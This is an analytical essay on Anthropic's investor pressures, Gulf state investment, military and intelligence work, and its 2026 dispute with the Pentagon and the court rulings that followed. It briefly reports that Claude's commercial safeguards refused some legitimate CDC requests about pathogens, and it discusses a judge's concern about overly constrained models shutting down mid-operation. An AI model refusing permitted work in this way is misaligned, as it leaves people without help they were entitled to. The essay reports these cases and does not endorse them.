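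Shareholders are another source of pressure. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its spring valuation of $965 billion. Revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year for about four years from the third-quarter rate. The listing price in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr, so investors who paid it were probably counting on at least that much growth. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity makes personal greed a weaker explanation for the company's conduct, but it does less to reduce the pressure, because the charities will also receive more if the share price rises.

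*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could tell Anthropic to delay its next training run, argues that neither its compute suppliers nor its public shareholders could. That seems right, since both groups gain if Claude sells more, but they would not necessarily oppose every delay. Anthropic's shares rose in November when it put off its next main training run by at least six weeks, perhaps because investors also lose money if a model goes badly wrong.

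On these numbers, Anthropic can afford a pause of a few months while safeguards catch up, which is the kind its old policy most plausibly required. But its sales need to roughly triple within a few years and its customers can switch at any time, so it is under pressure to release new models quickly to win and keep them. That pressure can influence a decision about whether a model has had enough testing, even if the company is far from bankruptcy.

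### What investors were told about safety and profit

Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that it has a duty to balance profit against its public purpose. Investors who buy the shares therefore have notice that directors may lawfully accept lower profits for the sake of safety, though they do not have to.

The risk factors contain many warnings about the technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. It also wrote that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

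Mills reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that its success depended in large part on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The original Responsible Scaling Policy would have required a pause in that situation, which Anthropic now lists as a risk for shareholders to consider.

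Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also noticed that Anthropic wrote little in it about paying for safety. This is partly because lawyers write prospectuses to prevent lawsuits, and much of the text is routine. But a company that seriously expected to give up large profits for safety would have good reason to tell shareholders so prominently, because they could sue if it surprised them. The mild language is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic does not expect the cost to be large.

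### Replies on Anthropic's behalf

Anthropic originally argued that safety research needs expensive frontier models. That explains why it needs a lot of capital, but not why its commitments total $900 billion. Their size reflects how much Anthropic hopes to sell and how fast it wants its research to progress. To defend that scale on safety grounds, the company has to rely on its "race to the top" argument.

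Defenders also say that much of the capacity serves customers rather than training more dangerous models. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion. Together these exceed the 55% of revenue that Zinner reports for all compute, so one of the accounts must include a broader category of costs. On either account, serving customers made up only between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the cost. The defenders' claim therefore fits what Anthropic expects of its contracts better than how it used its computing in early 2026, though the customer share may well rise as sales grow, and research computing also includes experiments and safety work.

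The same chips can usually both train models and run them. If Anthropic paused a training run, it could use the machines to serve customers or test its existing models, and it might need less expensive short-term capacity. This makes a pause cheaper and makes it harder for the company to argue that its contracts force it to keep training.

Kaplan offered another defence in his essay of December 4. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders usually overestimated the figure. On a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Anthropic spent more than thirty times that on short-term compute in the third quarter alone. So the contracts are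 not just for ever larger training runs, and it is a mistake to treat $900 billion of compute as a measure of how powerful the next Claude will be.

Kaplan's figures do not show that the compute is harmless, though. He attributed most of the recent progress to better algorithms, and called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for the research that finds them. If he is right, the capacity Anthropic has reserved for research could greatly speed up AI, including the automated research that Anthropic most wants the industry to slow down, even if no single run looks large.

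Anthropic could have paid for more flexible compute contracts. Short-term capacity costs more, but the company can stop paying for it, and suppliers sometimes agree to early exits even on very large deals, as in the SpaceXAI contract. The exits that Zinner describes in the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts apply only if the supplier does something wrong or fails to deliver. None of them lets Anthropic defer payments because it has decided a model is not yet safe.

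## Gulf state money and the case against authoritarian AI

Some of the capital behind those contracts came from funds owned by the governments of Abu Dhabi and Qatar, two Gulf monarchies. Anthropic has long argued that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian governments should not get the chips to build it. In a leaked July 2025 memo, Dario Amodei told staff that Gulf investment would enrich dictators and that the company would seek it anyway. Critics called this hypocrisy. Taking Gulf money while opposing authoritarian governments' access to chips can be consistent if the aim is to control who can build powerful AI. It is harder to reconcile with the company's broader language about authoritarianism, and harder still with signs that Abu Dhabi's state-linked technology companies use Claude.

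### The public case against authoritarian AI

Amodei made the case against authoritarian AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate", so democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes his strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead by scaling up quickly and blocking authoritarian states' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would then offer autocracies a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing.

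The strategy depends on chips because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and companies in the United States and allied countries make the best ones. A government that cannot get them will struggle to build such a model, however much money and talent it has. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that denying chips and chip-making tools to the Chinese Communist Party was perhaps the most important step available. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He also argued that if the controls put autocracies a few years behind, democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and make it safer.

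Anthropic's policy paper on the subject, *2028* (May 2026), contrasts two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it leaves loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The loopholes include chip smuggling and the rental of computing power in foreign data centres, which US export law did not cover. Chinese developers also use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

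Anthropic wrote in the paper, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It said it focused on the CCP because no other regime was as able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, but that its concern extended to any powerful authoritarian system with access to such AI.

Anthropic has acted on these views at some cost to its sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported in September that the company was ending service to majority Chinese-owned businesses, including their operations abroad. According to RTÉ, the rule applies to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The Decoder reported that Anthropic justified the rule by saying that authoritarian governments can legally force such firms to share data and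 work with intelligence agencies. The rule does not apply to Anthropic's own shareholders.

### How the money came in

The first Gulf stake in Anthropic came from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had bought shares in the company for $500 million in 2021. After FTX collapsed, a judge allowed it to sell the shares, which carried no votes. Dunya News' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* put the holding at 7.84% of the company. In March 2024 The Block, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers and that its executives cited national security. A story reposted by cryptonewz (2024) added that Anthropic had not ruled out other state funds, including Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Abu Dhabi.

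A company linked to Mubadala then agreed to buy nearly $500 million of the $884 million in Anthropic shares that FTX was selling, according to crypto.news' *FTX to sell $884m Anthropic stake to Abu Dhabi firm*. FTX was selling about two-thirds of its holding, or roughly 5.2% of Anthropic, so the Abu Dhabi company's portion was about 3% of Anthropic at the time. The proceeds went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, so Anthropic received no new capital.

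Journalists have often described what followed as a reversal. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds and then backtracked, and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an ethical reversal. According to the 2024 reports, however, Anthropic had excluded Saudi Arabia but was willing to let an Emirati fund buy shares. It changed course in 2025 by seeking investment from the Gulf for itself, but there is no good evidence that it had ever promised to refuse all Gulf money.

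Qatar came first. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, announced on September 2, 2025, that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round, and Anthropic listed it among the significant investors. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that nobody had disclosed the size of its stake. Anthropic announced its restrictions on Chinese-owned customers the same week.

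Abu Dhabi's largest investments came through MGX, an AI investment firm that Mubadala and the Emirati technology company G42 founded in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic named MGX as one of five co-leaders of a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Qatar's fund took part again. In May, Anthropic listed MGX, but not Qatar's fund, among the significant investors in the next round (Anthropic, 2026). *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX already owned some Anthropic shares before February and bought more in the November stock market listing.

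### The argument in the memo

In a July 2025 Slack memo obtained by WIRED, Amodei began by saying that there was "easily $100B or more" of capital in the Middle East, and that without it staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). The claim was plausible at the time, since that sum exceeded Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion (Fortune, 2026).

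He then admitted the moral drawback, writing, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." The American Bazaar also quotes him as saying, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

He was right about that principle, since any company that sells widely will benefit some bad people, but few critics hold that principle. They mostly object that Anthropic chose to make a repressive government a part-owner, which is different from failing to stop a bad person from buying a subscription. Anthropic could choose its investors in private rounds. It could also have a say when someone else was selling the shares, as it did in 2024 when it excluded Saudi buyers.

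Amodei's case depends on the difference between taking an autocracy's money and giving it control of computing power. His best public support for this distinction is in his January 2026 essay, which ranked the actors most likely to use AI to seize or abuse power. The CCP came first, democracies with strong AI industries second, and undemocratic countries with large data centres but no frontier developers of their own third. Amodei considered this third group a lesser risk than China because they could not advance the frontier, but he thought their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running there. He advised caution about putting very large data centres where legal protections were weak, though he saw some arguments for it if companies from democracies controlled them.

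A government that hosts a data centre has the machines within reach of its police, whereas a passive shareholder has nothing comparable to seize. The shareholder provides cash, which Anthropic spends largely on computing, and gets a claim on future profits. On this reasoning, Gulf investment helps a company in a democracy build AI, while a Gulf data centre might one day let an autocracy use that AI.

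Profits can also pay for data centres, though, and Abu Dhabi wants many more. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on a research visit to the UAE, found that G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times the capacity in its existing agreement with Microsoft. But the Emirati government was already rich, and its harder problem was getting American permission to import the chips. Gains on Anthropic shares therefore add little to its power over AI as long as the United States restricts those exports. If Washington lifted the restrictions, the distinction between money and computing power would offer much less protection.

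Amodei also conceded that investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. An investor can have this influence without voting rights, because a company that expects to raise more money has a reason not to offend anyone who might supply a large part of it. This was a real concern in 2025, when Anthropic had several funding rounds ahead of it. It matters less now that the company has ample cash and can sell shares to the public.

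Amodei dismissed the danger of looking hypocritical as a "Comms Headache". The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* reports that he blamed it on "very stupid" commentators with a poor understanding of the issues. This answers critics who think that opposing chip sales to China logically forbids taking money from Abu Dhabi, but not those who worry that the money will enrich a repressive government and give it leverage, because Amodei had just agreed that it would do both. He was candid with his employees about these drawbacks, but the public learned of them only through a leak.

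### Sheikh Tahnoon and Emirati surveillance

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chairs both MGX and G42. The Intercept collected earlier reports and research that link him to the surveillance of Emirati dissidents and human rights advocates and the hacking of their phones. In a 2020 investigation, Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, placed him at the centre of many such operations.

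The most relevant case for an AI company is ToTok, a messaging app. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the Emirati government was covertly using it to spy on people, and Marczak traced the app to Tahnoon and G42. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI had analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government thought suspicious. This resembles the automated surveillance Amodei warns about in his essays, though it was earlier and cruder.

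The UAE has no political parties or free press. The Intercept notes that the US State Department has cited credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the repression of people abroad. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, gives the country 18 points out of 100.

The Intercept also examined DNS data, the internet records that connect website names to numerical addresses, and found that G42 and MGX had both configured their servers to let staff use Anthropic's tools. This suggests that both organisations have used Claude, but it doesn't show how much or for what. Many investment firms use it for routine office work. Anthropic and G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX did not respond.

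Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE was, like China, "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He broadly agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China, but he took the Abu Dhabi stake as a sign that Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments are more "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy. He reasoned that AI companies can hope for lighter regulation if they persuade Washington that their success is a matter of national security.

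Anthropic benefits commercially from export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. But The National reported that its defence of strict export rules in 2025 irked Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, and both companies later invested in it. A company that cared only about its business would probably have been quieter about chips, so Tokson's explanation is less convincing for export controls than for Anthropic's general talk of democracy and authoritarianism, which does Anthropic little harm.

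### How much Abu Dhabi owns

MGX's stake in Anthropic is now much larger than the 0.13% or so that $500 million would have bought in the February 2026 round, at a valuation of $380 billion (0.5 ÷ 380). Varghese reported that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading. A $500 million stake bought in February would have gained less than $2 billion.

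MGX's stake must be worth more than its $20 billion gain, because MGX paid something for it. The gain alone is 1.1% of the company's first-day value of about $1.76 trillion, so MGX must own more than that share. If MGX had bought everything at the February price, it would have spent about $6 billion and would own about 1.5% of the company. This is only a rough guide, because MGX bought at several prices.

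MGX's stake is thus in the same range as those of Anthropic's big venture capital backers. Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake worth $25 billion after the first week of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Amazon's stake was already worth roughly $74 billion on paper in the spring, according to Fortune. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing, so it has far more leverage over the company than Abu Dhabi does.

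A stake of 1% or 2% would not let MGX outvote other shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. MGX therefore cannot control Anthropic, but it could still have the softer influence that Amodei described, which depends more on what an investor might do next than on what it owns. The Intercept thought the UAE's influence was probably limited and reported no decision that MGX had affected. After Qatar invested, Amodei again warned about data centres in undemocratic countries, a month before MGX co-led the February round. Anthropic's focus on China is poor evidence of Gulf influence, because Amodei was calling for technological sanctions on China before any of this money arrived.

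In 2026, Anthropic could probably have replaced Abu Dhabi's money without losing its place at the frontier. If MGX spent around $6 billion, that was a small part of the $95 billion Anthropic raised in its two private rounds that year, and investors were eager for its shares. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, but Anthropic kept accepting MGX's money when it had much less need for it.

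As for enriching dictators, the $20 billion gain is large, but it is unlikely to have determined whether the UAE could afford a surveillance programme. CSIS describes Tahnoon as the head of a sovereign wealth empire reportedly worth $1.5 trillion, and the gain adds a little over 1% to that.

### Which principle covers both?

Anthropic can consistently oppose chip exports and accept Gulf capital if its principle is that autocracies should not get the means to build or run powerful AI. Unlike chips, a small shareholding does not provide those means. A principle against profiting with repressive governments, or helping them profit, would rule out the Gulf money, but Amodei explicitly rejects that principle.

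The exclusion of Saudi buyers is harder to explain. The FTX shares had no votes and the money was not going to Anthropic, so the investment was about as passive as possible. If CNBC's sources were right, Anthropic's executives still thought a Saudi purchase raised a national security problem. It is also hard to imagine the company accepting a similar investment from the Chinese state. So Anthropic seems to think the identity of a passive shareholder matters, and it needs some further reason to treat the UAE as acceptable.

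The most likely reason is that the UAE is a partner of the United States. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had sold its holdings in Chinese technology firms and scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion in Chinese hardware, and Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. But CSIS was not fully persuaded. Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Tahnoon, and China remained the UAE's largest trading partner. The researchers advised American policymakers to proceed cautiously.

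Anthropic therefore seems to follow the principle that China and other adversaries of the United States must not get frontier AI, while friendly autocracies may invest and perhaps buy. That is a defensible foreign policy, and democracies have often worked with friendly autocracies against a more dangerous one. But it is narrower than saying that democracies must lead and authoritarian regimes must not. Of the four kinds of gap, this one is between conduct and a stated value, and Anthropic could reduce the gap by stating the principle it actually follows.

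Anthropic's case against authoritarian AI conflicts more with having Gulf customers than with having Gulf shareholders. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, even those based abroad, because Beijing could force them to hand over data or help its intelligence agencies. The same worry applies at least as strongly to G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Amodei's distinction between money and computing power cannot justify selling Claude to G42, because a customer uses the model itself. To defend those sales, Anthropic would have to explain why it trusts the Emirati government with Claude, or what limits it puts on G42's use.

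## Military and intelligence work, and the break with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, for work that includes intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic sought this business, which fits its view that democracies must lead in AI. In February 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand to drop its last two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business. The refusal is probably the best-known evidence that the safety brand affects Anthropic's conduct, although by then the company had allowed most of what a military might want from a language model.

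### From policy exceptions to a Pentagon contract

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would have ruled out much of this work. In June 2024 the company announced exceptions for selected government agencies, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where they had legal authority. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, the design or use of weapons, and malicious cyber operations.

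That November Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. Palantir would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through its own platform, on Amazon servers cleared for secret information. The partners did not publish a price. They said Claude would help officials find patterns in large amounts of data and review documents faster. But appeals court judges later wrote, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations".

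Much of what the public knows about the following two years comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

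A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why agencies wanted a separate version. The agency was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous germs will sometimes block people who work to fight those germs. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's work. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received awards with the same ceiling. Anthropic's award came to at most $100 million a year, which was less than 2% of its annualized revenue even that summer.

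Anthropic's rules for military users loosened over the same period. Lin found that by January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. A reader of the 2024 announcement would not have expected these permissions to follow, though the company could argue that a lawful attack by the US military was never "malicious" and so never fell under the 2024 ban. Throughout, the Pentagon's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

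### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and nobody has the staff to piece together millions of them. Powerful AI could combine them automatically into a comprehensive picture of any person's life.

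The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Amodei because, he argued, much of this surveillance is lawful, since Congress wrote the rules before anyone could combine the data so easily. In emails to the Pentagon, he also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

The restriction protects only Americans. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and he did not rule out mass surveillance abroad. That position is normal for an American defence contractor, but narrower than people might expect from a company whose charter promises to benefit humanity.

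Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, mainly because he thought current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. He also thought nobody had built the oversight such weapons would need. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and he thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

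Anthropic refused to supply Claude for autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet ready, and it offered to help get it ready. It has never refused on principle to help make such weapons, and Amodei's statement gives little support to the view that machines should never decide to kill.

Anthropic also had no practical way to enforce either restriction. According to Lin's order, the usage policy for military work is purely contractual. The company cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If officials broke the terms, Anthropic would probably learn of it from a leak or a news report, if at all. Contract terms still have some force, since government lawyers read them and officials may not want to explain a breach in court. But Anthropic could insist on both restrictions in its contracts without knowing whether they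 prevented anything, so they may do little for their aim even if the company never ignores them.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the same kind of clause in every contract for AI services.

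Amodei spent the winter trading draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin described the private exchanges as consistently respectful. But Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. The Pentagon took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations.

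By Michael's own account, calling Anthropic was a way to get an exception for a use that the contract would otherwise have prohibited, though a commander would understandably not want to telephone a software company in the middle of a mission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to control operations in any other way. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a military software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

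Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic removed the pause promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest.

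Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

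The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither chose Amodei. If every supplier added its own moral conditions, companies would be setting limits on national defence that no elected body had approved. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for punishing a company that declines to sell. After February 27, the dispute was mostly about the punishment.

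At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

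Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Associated Press, *Judge*, 2026). That evening, Amodei wrote to his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater" and that many of the public statements about the agreement were lies. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and said the memo did not reflect his considered views. He also promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost throughout the transition, because American forces were by then in "major combat operations".

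Negotiations were still under way. On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk. The two men never completed the deal, so outsiders do not know how far Anthropic would have compromised on its two restrictions.

### Two laws and two courts

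Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each law in a different court. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, gives this as part of the reason the courts' early rulings differed.

| Law | Whose sabotage it covers | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | "An adversary" | Federal district court, San Francisco | August 27: designation unlawful |
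| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 | "Any person" | Federal appeals court, Washington | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Congress wrote both laws to protect government systems from suppliers who might sabotage them or build in hidden functions. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. In her final ruling, on August 27, she found that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Under a standard test for such claims, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same anyway.

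The government could not prove this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and raised no supply chain concerns. Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute had reached the press. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

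The evidence of danger was thin. Michael explained the government's whole case in a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties. He warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI system. The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed collaboration on Claude Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

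Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps and that the law gave him no power to order a boycott by contractors. Her ruling also covered the decisions of eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the Pentagon remains free to drop Claude by lawful means.

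Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

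The same court upheld the designation on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

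Training alone can make a model refuse a request, so Katsas's worry does not depend on a secret off switch. Roughly this happened at the Centers for Disease Control, but the agency was using the commercial model, and the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before putting it into service. The Pentagon could also have dealt with the risk by choosing another supplier for the work. Refusals are a good reason to test a model carefully, but they have little in common with sabotage. Sabotage involves a supplier hiding what it is doing, and Anthropic had announced its restrictions and written them into the contract.

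Critics of the decision have focused on how the majority read the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Its main argument, as summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that if the ruling stands, the government can punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

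By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. The full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling is still in effect, which leaves contractors in an awkward position. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

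### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Claude was still on military systems, as Amodei's March 5 offer to keep supplying models during combat confirms. Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's questions about the use of its technology in "our warfighting systems". Neither man said which operations in Iran had involved Claude.

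Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Intercept wrote that Anthropic had helped bomb Tehran, but gave no details of what Claude had done.

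One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. Press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

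Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). His answer is believable, because Anthropic cannot see the military's requests, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone. The company sold a model for use in war under an arrangement that leaves its chief executive unable to find out for himself whether the model contributed to the deaths of children.

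No public evidence shows that Claude chose the school as a target or supplied the outdated information, or that the strike breached Anthropic's terms. If an officer approved the target, the weapon was not fully autonomous in Amodei's sense, regardless of what the software recommended.

That exposes a weakness in the restriction. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But the faster a system proposes targets, the more a reviewer relies on it, and at some point approval becomes a formality. Amodei ruled out fully autonomous weapons because frontier models were too unreliable. An unreliable model can also mislead a hurried officer, and Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to help with operational planning as long as a person made the decision.

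### What the refusal cost and what it earned

When Amodei refused, he knew what Hegseth was threatening. The $200 million contract was the smallest part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Lin's order records the company's estimate that the penalties together could reduce its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter, so even a $2 billion loss would have been more than a tenth of a year's sales at that rate. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and could not have known that a judge would block most of the penalties within a month.

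More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September, according to Reuters, Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions.

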